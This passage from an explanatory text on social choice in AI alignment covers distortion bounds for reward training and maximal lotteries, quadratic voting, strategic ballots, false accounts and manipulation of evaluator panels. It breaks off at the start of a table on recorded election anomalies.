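The bounds of K assume unlimited comparisons from randomly drawn people whose choices follow the formula above, and the lower one also assumes many possible responses. Gölz and colleagues proved both, as well as the lower bound for Borda, which holds for large η. They also proved that Borda's distortion is at most K², which grows with the square of η. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, reduced this to 2K, so the growth is only linear. They proved the same upper bound for Copeland, with a nearly matching lower bound for large η. (The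 older bound remains the tighter one when η is below about 3.8.)

Alipour and Goyal assume that people submit full rankings that follow the Plackett–Luce model. This is the Luce model from the section on majority rules, except that each person has their own weights, exp(η·u). The Bradley–Terry formula therefore holds for every person and every pair.

The proof for maximal lotteries is short. Near zero, the curve σ(η·d) rises by η/4 for each unit of d. Between d = 0 and d = 1, it rises by only σ(η) − ½ in total. These two slopes limit what a win rate can hide. If U(x) is the average utility of x, then for any x and y:

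(win rate of x over y) − ½ ≤ (η/4) · U(x) − (σ(η) − ½) · U(y)

Now let x be the maximal lottery and y the response with the highest average utility. No response beats a maximal lottery on average, so the left-hand side is at least zero. Rearranging gives U(y) ≤ K · U(x), because K is the ratio of the two slopes. A unit of utility can count up to K times as much in the win rates when it is split into many small gaps as when it is one large gap.

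Randomising therefore gives a better guarantee. Alipour and Goyal proved that any deterministic rule based on majority margins rounded to a fixed precision has distortion of at least about 5η/8 when η is large. Rules that use only first choices do much worse. If the option with the most first choices wins, distortion can reach about half the number of responses, up to a limit that grows exponentially with η. Alipour and Goyal give no bound for STV, which also counts first choices when eliminating options.

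All these results depend on people making mistakes. Someone who nearly always picks the same response probably cares more than someone who wavers, so how consistently people choose gives some information about how strong their preferences are. If everyone always picked their preferred response, the Borda count and every Condorcet-consistent rule would have infinite distortion. Even with mistakes, the guarantees are weak. At η = 10, maximal lotteries guarantee only a fifth of the available welfare, and the Borda count guarantees only a tenth.

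The bounds also leave out the penalty that keeps a trained model close to the original one. Gölz and colleagues proved that with this penalty, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in η. In their example, almost every comparison involves a popular response c, which the original model hardly ever gives. Reward training fits those comparisons well at the expense of the rare comparisons between a and b, and it scores b above a although a has a far higher average utility. The penalty prevents the model from switching to c, so the model gives b. Nash learning keeps its bound of K under any such penalty. However, the RLHF example requires the compared responses to differ greatly from those the original model tends to give. It is an open question how badly RLHF can do when the two match.

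Knowing which groups a user belongs to can help. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a method that learns different lotteries for users in different groups, again from one comparison per person. With enough data, it achieves the bound of K within every group the developer has named, even if the groups overlap. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite response that the penalty allows, the group's distortion approaches 1. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Both figures suggest that real losses can be small, though people's tastes in coffee may differ less than their views on assisted dying. The method gives different groups different answers, so it doesn't help a developer who wants one moral standard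 for everyone.

### Why the price is quadratic

Quadratic voting tries to collect the missing information by giving people a reason to reveal it. Consider a vote between two options. Suppose a voter would gain g if their side won, and each vote they buy raises its chance of winning by q. Then v votes bring an expected gain of q·g·v and cost v². The cost rises at a rate of 2v, so the voter keeps buying until 2v = q·g, which gives

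v = q·g / 2

If q is the same for everybody, people buy votes in proportion to their gains, and the side with more to gain in total wins. Suppose three people would each gain 10 from one option and a fourth would gain 40 from the other. At q = 0.1, the three buy half a vote each and the fourth buys two, so the fourth person wins by 2 votes to 1.5, whereas the three would win a majority vote.

Under other prices, votes are not proportional to gains. If v votes cost v^a, the same calculation gives votes proportional to g^(1/(a − 1)). At a = 3, votes are proportional to the square root of the gain, so the three people win by about 3 to 2 even though they have less at stake in total. At a = 1.5, votes are proportional to the square of the gain, so the fourth person would win even if the other three stood to gain 20 each, or 60 in total against 40. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*,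 proved that only a quadratic price gives the right result for every possible set of gains, provided that all voters agree on q. As the price becomes closer to linear, the person with the strongest preference decides the result alone. As it becomes steeper, everyone buys about one vote, and the rule becomes a majority vote.

### The efficiency theorem

In reality, q depends on what everyone else does. Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, worked out what happens when each voter estimates it from what they know about the population. Their theorem assumes the following:

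- There are two options.
- Each person's gain or loss is private and comes independently from the same bounded distribution, which everyone knows.
- People pay for votes with money and value money in direct proportion to its amount.
- Each voter acts alone and maximises their own expected payoff.
- The result changes smoothly rather than abruptly when the vote is almost tied.

Under these conditions, the expected share of welfare lost tends to zero as the number of voters grows. This holds in every equilibrium in which people with the same gain buy the same number of votes.

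The proof is harder than the simple derivation because voters do not all face the same q. If one option has more support on average, its supporters expect to win, and each buys on the order of 1/N votes, where N is the number of voters. Their total therefore stays near a fixed number as N grows. If the result also switches sharply near a tie, one person with an extreme preference for the losing side can buy enough votes to overturn the result alone. The probability that such a person exists is of order 1/N, so the expected loss still approaches zero as the population grows.

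The theorem gives no useful guarantee for a panel of 23, but other evidence is encouraging. Lalley and Weyl cite numerical work in which QV rarely lost more than a few percentage points of welfare in smaller populations, and laboratory experiments in which people's votes were roughly proportional to what they stood to gain. *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* (Weyl, 2015) estimates that even collusion would do little harm in plausible cases.

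### What changes when credits are free

Practical versions of QV, such as one that Colorado legislators used for budget proposals, replace money with credits. This prevents rich voters from outspending poor ones, but it also removes the reason to save, because leftover credits, unlike dollars, may be worth nothing outside the vote. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) therefore doesn't subtract credits spent from the voter's payoff and only limits how many the voter can spend.

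Suppose an evaluator has B credits to divide among several two-way questions and each vote has the same chance q of deciding any of them. If the evaluator would gain g_j on question j, the best division is

v_j = √B · g_j / √(g₁² + g₂² + …)

The votes don't depend on the chance q. They also don't depend on the overall strength of the evaluator's feelings, because doubling every gain leaves the votes unchanged. The ballot therefore shows which questions matter most to this person, but not whether they care more than other people do. On a single question with two options, everyone who has a preference spends the whole budget, so QV becomes a majority vote.

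Georgescu and colleagues argue that results about paid votes also apply to fixed budgets in large populations, because each person would spend very little anyway. This argument holds only if voters have a reason to save some of their budget, and voters in the paper's model have no such reason.

Lalley and Weyl avoid the problem by assuming that credits keep their value, because voters in their 2018 model face many separate decisions and can save credits for later ones. They also assume that society regards the original distribution of credits as fair, so gains measured in credits are the right thing to add up. A developer could approximate the first assumption by giving each evaluator one budget for hundreds of prompts. Voting data cannot confirm the second, which is an ethical judgement that equal budgets should count equally.

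Some of the proofs' conditions are doubtful in AI training, whatever people use to buy votes. Each prompt may have only a few evaluators, and their moral views are often correlated because people share a religion or culture. Evaluators may also judge what is right for other users rather than what they would gain themselves.

### The 23 evaluators with 100 credits each

With three responses on the ballot, credits do show the relative strength of an evaluator's preferences, which rankings leave out. Suppose each of the 23 evaluators has 100 credits to spend on the three answers about assisted dying. As before, A argues for a position, B declines to discuss the ethics, and C sets out both sides.

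| Evaluators | Ranking | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C | Credits spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | ABC | 9 | 4 | 0 | 97 |
| 4 | ACB | 9 | 0 | 4 | 97 |
| 4 | CAB | 6 | 0 | 8 | 100 |
| 2 | CBA | 0 | 6 | 8 | 100 |
| 9 | BCA, if they like C nearly as much as B | 0 | 8 | 6 | 100 |
| 9 | BCA, if they like C much less than B | 0 | 9 | 4 | 97 |

If the nine BCA evaluators like C nearly as much as B, C wins with 118 votes, against 100 for B and 96 for A. If they like C much less than B, B wins with 109 votes, against 100 for C and 96 for A. The rankings are the same in both cases, so every rule that uses only rankings must choose the same response in both. QV chooses C, which surveys the arguments, in the first case and B, which declines to discuss the ethics, in the second.

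A can also win. Suppose the nine cast (0, 8, 6), while the eight people who rank A first care only about A and put all their credits on it, casting (10, 0, 0). A then gets 104 votes, C gets 102 and B gets 84. So under QV, any of the three options can win with the same 23 rankings.

### More than two options

Ballots like these, which only allow votes in favour, have a weakness when there are more than two options. A vote for an option with no chance of winning is wasted, so voters who care about the result put all their votes on whichever of the two apparent front runners they prefer. Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers*, point out that any two options can become the front runners because everybody expects them to, so the best option may not be one of them.

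Eguia and colleagues' solution is to let people buy votes against options as well as for them. For each option, a person pays in proportion to the square of the number of votes they buy, and the mechanism shares this money among the other voters. It then chooses an option at random, with probability proportional to exp(V), where V is the option's net vote total. Eguia and colleagues proved that, in every symmetric equilibrium, the probability of choosing the option with the highest average value approaches 1 as the population grows, while each person's payment shrinks to zero. The main conditions are that people's values are independent draws from a known distribution and that no two options have the same average value.

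In their numerical example, 300 people split almost evenly into two camps. One camp values the three options at 3, 2 and 0, and the other at 0, 2 and 3. The middle option has the highest total value, and the mechanism selects it more than 96 per cent of the time. If everyone cast one vote for their favourite, the middle option would never win. Like the Borda count, QV can therefore favour a compromise, but it does so because people value the compromise highly, not merely because they rank it second.

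Allowing votes against an option can also change the result for the 23 evaluators. In the case where A won with 104 votes, suppose each person instead votes for or against every response in proportion to how far it lies above or below their own average, rounding to fit the budget. The eight who care only about A cast (8, −4, −4), the CAB group (2, −8, 5), the CBA group (−8, 2, 5) and the BCA group (−8, 5, 2). C wins with 16 net votes, while B gets −15 and A gets −16. A loses because the eleven people who rank it last can now spend most of their credits voting against it.

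Eguia and colleagues warn that their result can fail in small groups, when preferences are correlated, or when supporters of a worse option overestimate how much their votes matter and buy too many. They don't recommend the mechanism for citizens' ideological choices, partly because wealth affects how much people will pay for votes.

Georgescu and colleagues prove that QV is independent of clones if a new option doesn't change anyone's votes for the existing ones, but a fixed credit budget makes that condition hard to meet. In the case where B won with 109 votes, suppose the developer adds a paraphrase of B and everyone wants to support both wordings equally. The BCA ballot (0, 9, 4) would become (0, 9, 9, 4), with the paraphrase listed after B, and would need 178 credits. If everyone who exceeds the budget scales their votes down to fit, A wins with about 94 votes, C gets 89 and each wording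 of B gets 86. The paraphrase helped B under the Borda count and made no difference under instant runoff, but under QV it makes B lose.

### Whether strong feelings should count for more

Suppose 100 evaluators each have 100 credits for 100 questions about a model's behaviour. Ninety of them care about every question equally and buy one vote on each. The other ten have a terminal illness and put all their credits on whether the model should explain the law on assisted dying, which gives them ten votes each. If the ninety all take the other side, the ten still win by 100 to 90, but they have no influence on the other 99 questions. The ten would lose under head-to-head majority rules, and the Borda count would give each of them no more weight than anyone else, so this is QV's best case.

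However, ten fanatics who care only about making the model condemn a religion whenever a user mentions it could cast the same ballots and also win by 100 to 90. The quadratic rule limits them, since it gives each of them ten votes for 100 credits rather than 100, but it limits the ten patients in the same way. A ballot doesn't record whether someone feels strongly because the answer will affect their own life or because they want to control how others live.

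One can reply that a fanatic's frustration is real, so a theory that adds up satisfied preferences has to count it. Many people would reject that theory for this reason. Strong feelings are also poor evidence about what is right, which matters if evaluators are reporting moral judgements rather than their own interests.

QV with equal budgets can underrepresent people who care deeply about many things. A severely disabled person might depend on the model's answers to all 100 questions, for example about medicines, benefits and legal rights, while another person might have only a faint opinion about each. Both buy one vote per question. Equal budgets therefore reward people for having few concerns rather than strong ones, and someone who depends on the system for many things can get less protection than someone with a single grievance.

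Equal budgets still have a good defence, because they stop anyone from gaining influence by claiming to feel more strongly than others. Voting with money would let people show how strongly they feel overall, but their votes would also reflect their wealth. If an extra dollar matters a tenth as much to a rich person as to a poor one, the rich person will be willing to pay ten times as much for the same benefit and so will buy ten times as many votes.

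A model trained on QV results would tend to follow the majority where opinions are spread evenly, and defer to committed groups on the subjects they care about most. It might obey a religious prohibition that most users find pointless, because believers spent their credits on it and nobody else thought it worth opposing.

### Asking richer questions instead

A developer can get some information about strength of preference without using quadratic voting. Halpern and colleagues describe several results in which slightly richer questions provide information that single comparisons don't, given certain assumptions about the structure of people's preferences. Two comparisons from each person can be enough to recover the whole distribution of voter types, and asking people to pick the best of three responses can identify preferences almost completely.

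The hidden minority at the start of this section shows why. Suppose each person compares response h with two different rivals, and their mistakes are independent. Nearly all of the 31.6 per cent who need h choose it both times. About 37 per cent of all people choose h twice, whereas any other response wins both of its comparisons 25 per cent of the time. If people instead pick the best of three under the Plackett–Luce model, h wins about 42 per cent of the time in any set that contains it. In sets without h, each response wins a third of the time. Either method can distinguish h from the other responses, which single comparisons could not do.

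The training method has to use the extra information. Gölz and colleagues proved that the Borda count and maximal lotteries have a distortion of at least K however many comparisons each person makes, because these rules, like standard reward training, ignore which answers came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues note that developers often collect rankings of several responses and then split them into pairs, which discards the information that would have identified h.

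Response times may also help, since a quick choice can indicate a strong preference. They are easy to record, but people also answer quickly because they read fast or don't care, and those who care most about a moral question may need the longest to answer it.

These methods have their own version of the equal-budget assumption, since the proofs about distortion give everyone the same η. Under that assumption, people who answer more consistently appear to have stronger preferences. But someone with utilities half as large and an η twice as large would make the same choices, and asking more questions can't distinguish these cases. A developer who infers strength from consistency therefore gives more weight to decisive people, whether or not they have more at stake.

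## Proofs about strategic ballots, false accounts and control of the options

An evaluator who knows how a developer counts ballots can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their view. A rule is strategyproof if no voter can gain this way, however the others vote. The Borda count, STV and quadratic voting all fail this test when there are three or more options, and so does nearly every other rule.

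### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Michael Dummett and the mathematician Robin Farquharson conjectured in 1961 that voters must sometimes be able to gain by lying about their preferences. Allan Gibbard proved this in 1973, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite did so independently in 1975. Their theorem covers rules that accept any set of rankings, always return a single winner and allow at least three options to win. Under every such rule, either one voter is a dictator, whose favourite among the possible winners always wins, or there is some set of ballots where a voter can gain by lying.

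The proof for two voters, Ana and Ben, shows how a dictator arises. Once Ana has submitted her ballot, Ben has a menu of options that he can still make win. A strategyproof rule must choose his favourite from this menu, because otherwise he could get it by submitting a different ballot. The same holds for Ana. It follows that an option wins if both rank it first, and that Ben's menu always includes Ana's first choice and depends only on that choice.

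Suppose Ana's first choice is X, and Ben's menu contains X and Y but not Z. If Ana's ranking is XZY and Ben's is ZYX, Y wins. But if Ana copied Ben's ballot, Z would win, and she prefers Z to Y. A partial menu therefore gives Ana a reason to lie. Under a strategyproof rule, Ben's menu must contain either Ana's favourite alone, which makes Ana the dictator, or every possible winner, which makes Ben the dictator.

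The theorem doesn't apply when only two options can win, and a simple majority vote is then strategyproof. It also doesn't apply when the ballots meet Duncan Black's condition for options on a line. Choosing the median voter's favourite is then strategyproof without making any voter a dictator.

The 23 evaluators nearly fit this condition. On the line from B (decline to discuss the ethics) through C (survey the arguments) to A (argue for a position), nine favour B, six favour C and eight favour A, so the median is C. But the four ABC evaluators break the condition because they like C least. If three of them claim to favour B, the median moves to B, which they prefer to C.

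Richer ballots don't avoid the problem, because Gibbard proved a version of the theorem for ballots of any form, including the credits of quadratic voting. He later showed that rules involving chance are strategyproof only if they are lotteries among simpler rules, each of which either depends on only one voter's ballot or chooses between two fixed options. This result also assumes that voters may have any preferences.

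The theorem doesn't show how often voters would benefit from lying, or whether they know enough about the other ballots to lie successfully. It also doesn't show that a lie makes the result worse for everyone else.

### Strategic ballots from the 23 evaluators

In each of these cases, everyone who lies prefers the new winner to the old one.

| Rule | Honest winner | False ballots | New winner |
|---|---|---|---|
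| Borda count | C | Two or three of the nine BCA evaluators submit BAC | B |
| Instant runoff | A | Two of the nine BCA evaluators submit CBA | C |
| Ranked pairs, Schulze and Kemeny | B | Both CBA evaluators submit CAB | C |
| Quadratic voting, if the nine like C nearly as much as B | C | Three of the nine BCA evaluators put all 100 credits on B | B |

Under the Borda count, the lie is to rank a strong rival last, which is known as burying. Each BCA evaluator who does this moves a point from C to A. After two such ballots, B has 24 points, C has 23 and A has 22. In reward training, an evaluator tells the same lie by choosing A over C whenever that pair comes up.

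Burying can also backfire. If four of the nine do it, A draws level with B on 24 points. If five or more do it, A wins, although all nine like A least. Supporters of C are also tempted to bury B. If everyone who ranks B or C first puts the other last, A wins with 31 points to B's 22 and C's 16, despite coming last on honest ballots. Members of parliament in Kiribati apparently buried strong rivals when they used the Borda count to nominate presidential candidates.

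Burying doesn't help a voter's favourite under instant runoff, because the count doesn't use the voter's lower choices until the favourite has been eliminated. Voters are instead tempted to abandon a favourite that will lose anyway. If two BCA evaluators rank C first, A and C have eight first choices each and B has seven. The count eliminates B, and C beats A by 15 to 8. The nine BCA evaluators lose nothing, since B would have lost anyway, and they avoid A, the response they like least. Because 15 of the 23 evaluators prefer C to A, this lie arguably improves the result.

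The majority rules choose B on honest ballots because they override A's one-vote victory over B, the narrowest in the cycle. If both CBA evaluators move A above B, A's margin over B grows from one vote to five. B's three-vote victory over C is then the narrowest, so the rules override it instead and C wins. Under a maximal lottery, the same lie raises C's probability from 9 to 33 per cent and lowers the probability of A, which the two evaluators like least, from 27 to 20 per cent.

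Under quadratic voting, the nine BCA evaluators can gain by hiding how much they like C. Honest ballots give C 118 votes and B 100. If three of the nine put all their credits on B, B gets 106 and C gets 100. Those three ballots, which were supposed to show how strongly the evaluators prefer each response, then reflect their guesses about which responses are close to winning.

When STV fills several places, it also tempts voters to free ride, which means ranking another option above a sure winner so that their ballots count in full for that option. Suppose 100 people are choosing two principles for a constitution, so the quota is 34 votes. All of them rank "do not deceive the user" first, and 45 rank principle a second while 55 rank b second. The honesty principle wins a place, and its surplus gives b 36.3 votes and a 29.7, so b wins the other. But if 20 of the 45 rank a first instead, the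 honesty principle still wins with 80 votes. Those 20 ballots now count in full for a, which reaches 34.4 votes against 31.6 for b and wins the second place. If all 100 people rank their second choice first, a and b win both places, and the constitution loses the principle that everyone considered most important.

### How hard it is to find a useful lie

Some theorists hoped that even where a voting rule could not rule out strategic ballots, finding one would be too hard to compute. John Bartholdi and James Orlin proved in 1991 that it is NP-complete to decide whether one voter, who knows all the other ballots, can make a given option win under STV. No known method solves every case without a search that grows explosively with the number of options. The problem is hard because moving one option on a ballot can change which option the count eliminates first, and every later elimination depends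 on that.

The Borda count offers no such protection against a single liar. Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick showed in 1989 that a simple method finds a successful false ballot whenever one exists. The voter puts the option they want to win first, then lists the others in order of their points from the other ballots, lowest first. For one evaluator whose true ranking is BCA, the other 22 ballots give A 20 points, B 22 and C 24. Using this method, the evaluator submits BAC, which brings B level with C at 24. In this example, a single liar can therefore force a tie but not a clear win.

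Coordinating several Borda ballots is harder, and two research teams proved in 2011 that the problem is NP-complete even for two liars. However, Michael Zuckerman, Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein had already found a fast method that needs at most one more liar than the minimum. A campaign of 50 people can usually recruit one more, so the NP-completeness result offers little protection against it.

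Proofs of this kind show only that some cases are hard. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, and anyone can try them all. Ten can be ranked in about 3.6 million ways, which a computer can check quickly. For longer lists, Toby Walsh found in experiments published in 2010 that a program could nearly always find a successful lie under STV or show that none existed. A voter's main obstacle is usually not knowing the other ballots.

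Developers can preserve that ignorance by keeping ballots secret until the vote closes and giving evaluators randomly chosen prompts so that nobody knows which contests their answers will affect. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the count, and voters may need only a rough poll to learn which responses are in contention.

### False accounts and traded votes

Someone who controls several accounts can change the result of a close vote under any rule that counts the extra ballots, without needing a clever ballot. In the 23-evaluator example, one false account submitting BAC makes B the Borda winner. Two false accounts submitting BCA make B win the instant runoff, and two submitting CAB make C win under ranked pairs.

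Quadratic voting has a further weakness, because splitting a fixed number of credits among accounts increases the number of votes they buy. One account with 100 credits can buy ten votes for an option. Four accounts with 25 credits each can buy five votes apiece, or 20 in total. In general, B credits spread evenly over m accounts buy

m · √(B/m) = √(m · B)

votes. With 100 accounts of one credit each, 100 credits buy 100 votes, and the quadratic price has no effect at all. This attack requires credits that people can buy or transfer. If every account instead receives its own 100 credits, four accounts can cast 40 votes, which is the same fourfold gain that false accounts bring in an ordinary election.

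Real people can get a similar advantage by trading support. Suppose two evaluators each care about a different cause. Acting alone, each spends 100 credits on ten votes for their own cause. If they both agree to buy seven votes for each cause, each evaluator spends 49 + 49 = 98 credits, and each cause gets 14 votes. Spreading the votes helps because each extra vote a person buys on a question takes more credits than the one before.

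Trading lowers the number of committed people needed to win. In an earlier example, ten people who put all their credits on one question beat 90 people who spread theirs evenly, by 100 votes to 90. Two such groups with different causes could each win with seven members if everyone split their credits between the two questions, because 14 people casting seven votes each would produce 98 votes on each question. Weyl's estimate that collusion would do little harm in plausible cases came from a model in which people pay for votes with money. Evaluators with free credits that they can't use elsewhere have less reason to hold back.

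Identity checks are the obvious defence against false accounts, but they remove participants' anonymity and exclude people without documents. Both problems matter when the questions concern religion or sexuality. A secret ballot makes vote trades harder to enforce, since neither partner can prove how they voted. A developer could also give less weight to accounts that vote alike, but members of a small religious community may vote alike because they share a belief, and this defence would reduce their influence as if they were one person with many accounts.

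### Averages, medians and one dishonest evaluator

Changing how a developer combines ratings can reduce the incentive to lie. Suppose three evaluators rate from 0 to 10 how cautious a chatbot's medical advice should be, and each wants the result to be as close as possible to their honest answer. Their honest answers are 3, 6 and 6, so the mean is 5. If the other two answer honestly, the first evaluator can lower the mean to 4 by answering 0, and either of the others can raise it to 6 by answering 9.

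The median is 6, and exaggeration doesn't move it. An evaluator whose answer is below the median can change it only by answering above it, which can only move the result further from what they want. But the median also ignores how far away the first evaluator's answer is, so it would still be 6 if that person honestly wanted 0.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to reward training. In its model, each of k evaluators labels n pairs of responses. An evaluator's utility for a response is a sum of its features, weighted by how much that evaluator values each one. Honest evaluators choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, so they sometimes pick the response they like less. A dishonest evaluator labels the pairs as if their own weights were different. The developer wants the policy with the highest average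 utility.

An evaluator can gain by lying about their preferences. In a small example, response a has half a unit of each of two features, while b has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. One evaluator values only the first feature and another values only the second. Their combined utility is 1 for a and 0.75 for b, so training on honest labels selects a, which gives the first evaluator 0.5. If that evaluator pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, a's apparent total falls to 0.5. Training then selects b, which gives the first evaluator 0.75. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that evaluators can gain from such lies under two training methods designed for people with different preferences. One maximises average utility and the other maximises the utility of the worst-off person.

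A single dishonest evaluator can eliminate almost all of the total utility. Suppose ten evaluators each get a utility of 1 from response a and nothing from b, while an eleventh gets 0.01 from b and nothing from a. Response b also has a large amount of a feature that nobody cares about. If the eleventh evaluator labels responses as though they cared enormously about this feature, b can appear to be worth slightly more than 10 to them. Training then selects b, and total utility falls from 10 to 0.01. This can happen because the model allows one person to claim a preference as strong as those of the other ten combined. If all ten cared as strongly as the model allows, one liar could not outweigh them.

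Preventing evaluators from ever lying to get a better result can also greatly reduce welfare, most of all when a good compromise exists. Kleine Buening and colleagues used the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method can end up with only 1/k of the best achievable welfare, where k is the number of evaluators. With 23 evaluators, that is about 4 per cent. For example, each of the 23 might have a favourite response worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, while all of them value one shared alternative at 0.99. The alternative is worth 22.77 in total, but a rule that follows one person's first choice, even a person drawn at random, selects a response worth only 1.

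Their own method, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, accepts a small incentive to lie in return for better results. It fits a separate set of weights to each evaluator's labels and takes the median weight for each feature. Because the weights are only estimates, it considers every set of medians consistent with the data and picks the policy whose worst result across them is best. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the most an evaluator can gain by lying is

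κ · √(d/n)

where d is the number of features and κ is larger when the evaluator's comparisons leave some possible policies poorly covered. Four times as many comparisons per person halve the bound. The corresponding bound on lost welfare is

√(d/k) + κ* · k · √(d/n)

where κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. More evaluators reduce the first term but increase the second. If the developer recruits four times as many people, each must label 16 times as many pairs to keep the second term from growing.

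The guarantee assumes that a model can change each feature of its behaviour independently, for instance by becoming blunter without becoming less cautious. Under that assumption and with unlimited data, the method sets each feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if the median is negative. This is in effect a majority vote on every feature, so a minority with much at stake can lose, as it can under the majority rules.

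The welfare bound also depends on the median weight approaching the average as the panel grows. This happens if opinion is spread symmetrically, but not if it is skewed. For example, if 60 per cent of people give a feature a weight of 1 and 40 per cent give it −2, the average is −0.2 and the median is 1, however many people take part.

Other researchers have designed payments that make honest labelling the most profitable choice. Kleine Buening and colleagues think such payments are often impractical. The payments would also have to outweigh what an evaluator gains from changing the model, and a committed campaigner on assisted dying could gain a great deal.

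### Voting prompt by prompt and random dictatorship

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, found strategyproof rules by treating each choice between two responses as a separate vote. They again assumed that people value responses by summing weighted features, and measured the total welfare from a model's choices across all the prompts it will face. Under voting by issues, each person states which of the two responses they prefer for every prompt, and extra support for a response never makes the model less likely to choose it. A false vote on one prompt can't help on another, so each person does best by voting honestly on every prompt. One such rule is to take a separate majority vote on each prompt.

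Another is random dictatorship, which answers each prompt the way a randomly drawn person would. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that the developer doesn't have to store a model of every person. A single model that randomizes its answers can give each person the same expected welfare as random dictatorship would, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes.

They also proved that ordinary reward training belongs to this strategyproof family if evaluators always pick the response they prefer and the model faces the same mix of choices in use as in training. This seems to conflict with the result that evaluators can gain by lying under the Borda count, which reward training approximates. The two results differ in what happens after the reward model is fitted.

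Suppose the model for the 23 evaluators repeatedly faces a random pair of the three responses and chooses between them with the probabilities that the fitted Bradley–Terry model predicts. It then chooses each response in proportion to its Borda points, so it chooses C 36 per cent of the time, B 35 per cent and A 29 per cent. A BCA evaluator who buries C moves 1/69 of the probability from C to A, which makes the result worse for them. Burying helps only if the developer optimises so hard that a one-point lead makes a response almost certain to be chosen.

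The result also changes if honest evaluators are expected to make mistakes that follow the Bradley–Terry model. Evaluators can then gain by exaggerating how strong their preferences are, because more consistent labels have more influence on the fit. A developer would find this hard to detect, since evaluators exaggerate by always choosing the response they really prefer.

Random dictatorship can in theory lose almost all the available welfare, for example when a few people care intensely and everyone else leans weakly the other way. To measure this loss on real preferences, Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted weights to people's choices in four datasets, which cover who should receive a kidney, where a charity should send food, which chatbot response is better and whom a self-driving car should spare in trolley problems. They measured losses on a scale where the model with the highest total welfare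 loses nothing and a model that chooses at random loses 100 per cent.

| Choices | Welfare lost | Average majority margin | Accuracy in predicting people's other choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% |
| Chatbot responses | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% |
| Food distribution | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% |

The loss is larger where people disagree more. A margin of 0.66 corresponds to an average split of about 83 to 17, and a margin of 0.41 to about 70 to 30. The trolley figure is the least reliable, because the fitted weights predicted people's other choices only slightly better than a coin toss. The food data come from only 19 people. All four figures rely on estimates of how strongly people feel, based on their choices in tests where nobody had a reason to lie. They therefore estimate the loss from protecting against lying, but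 not how much harm lying would do without that protection.

Random dictatorship also spread welfare more evenly than ordinary reward training or the welfare-maximising model when people's choices were close to deterministic. But it gives every participant, including malicious ones, a share of the model's answers. If one evaluator in 1,000 wants the model to help with poisonings, that person would decide one in 1,000 of the relevant answers under random dictatorship, but would have no effect under a majority vote. A developer would need to remove such responses before the lottery, and the proof doesn't cover the power this gives to whoever decides what to remove.

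### Control over evaluators, options and opinions

A strategyproof rule can't stop the people who organise a vote from manipulating it. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) defines manipulation as any action that shifts society's combined values in the direction the manipulator wants. This includes casting false ballots, as well as influencing who has standing (whose values count) and how the developer measures and combines those values.

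Recruitment can decide the result in the 23-evaluator example. If the developer leaves out the four CAB evaluators, B wins the Borda count with 24 points, against 17 for C and 16 for A. B also wins the instant runoff by 11 to 8 and beats both rivals head to head. The developer might leave those four out deliberately, or because they don't speak the language of the survey. Drawing participants at random from the whole population limits the organiser's influence, but many of those selected may refuse, and the people who accept may hold different views from those who refuse.

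Control of the options can matter even more. Each of the three responses beats one of the others head to head, so it wins if the developer offers the 23 people only those two. The Borda count, instant runoff and the majority rules all pick the same winner when there are two options, so whoever decides which response to remove can make any of the three win without changing the rule or the ballots.

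The order of comparisons can have the same effect. If the developer compares two responses and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins, because each response loses to one of the others. An attacker who can add responses can also influence the result, but needs to know which rule the developer uses, because paraphrases of B helped it under the Borda count and hurt it under quadratic voting with fixed budgets.

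Baum lists loaded questions among the abuses of measurement. Evaluators might rank Response B differently if the ballot described it as "refuses to answer" rather than "respects the user's relationship with their doctor". Publishing the prompts, the candidate responses and the method that generated them would let critics detect some of this bias, but it would also help people plan strategic ballots.

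Manipulators can also change people's values, or change who is in the population. In Baum's most extreme example, someone kills everyone with opposing moral views, and a system that follows the values of the living would then adopt the killer's. He argues that genocide has already left Indigenous peoples' values underrepresented among the living. Milder methods, such as disinformation, change people's values but leave their ballots sincere. A popular chatbot could have a similar effect without anyone intending it, if people who have adopted the moral views it expresses later evaluate its successor.

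Baum points out that teaching ethics also changes people's values, and most people would want to allow that. A developer therefore needs a standard for telling legitimate persuasion from abuse. Baum argues that this standard can't come from society's combined values, because it helps to determine what those values are. His paper is a conceptual survey and doesn't estimate how likely these manipulations are. But the circularity he describes applies to every voting rule in this field, because someone must decide who votes and on what before any voting starts.

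## How often the paradoxes occur in recorded votes

Most of the failures described so far came from ballots constructed to produce them. Some governments publish the full ranked ballots from their elections, so researchers can recount them and see how often the same failures occur in practice.

### Failures under STV and instant runoff

*Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* (McCune and Graham-Squire, 2023) analysed the ballots from 1,079 Scottish council elections, nearly all of which filled several seats by STV. A typical contest had six to eight candidates for three or four seats, and about 4,800 voters. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) did the same for 182 American instant-runoff elections. It included only elections in which nobody had a majority of first choices, because the failures it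 covers can't happen otherwise.

| Failure | Scotland (1,079 elections) | United States (182 elections) |
|---|---|---|
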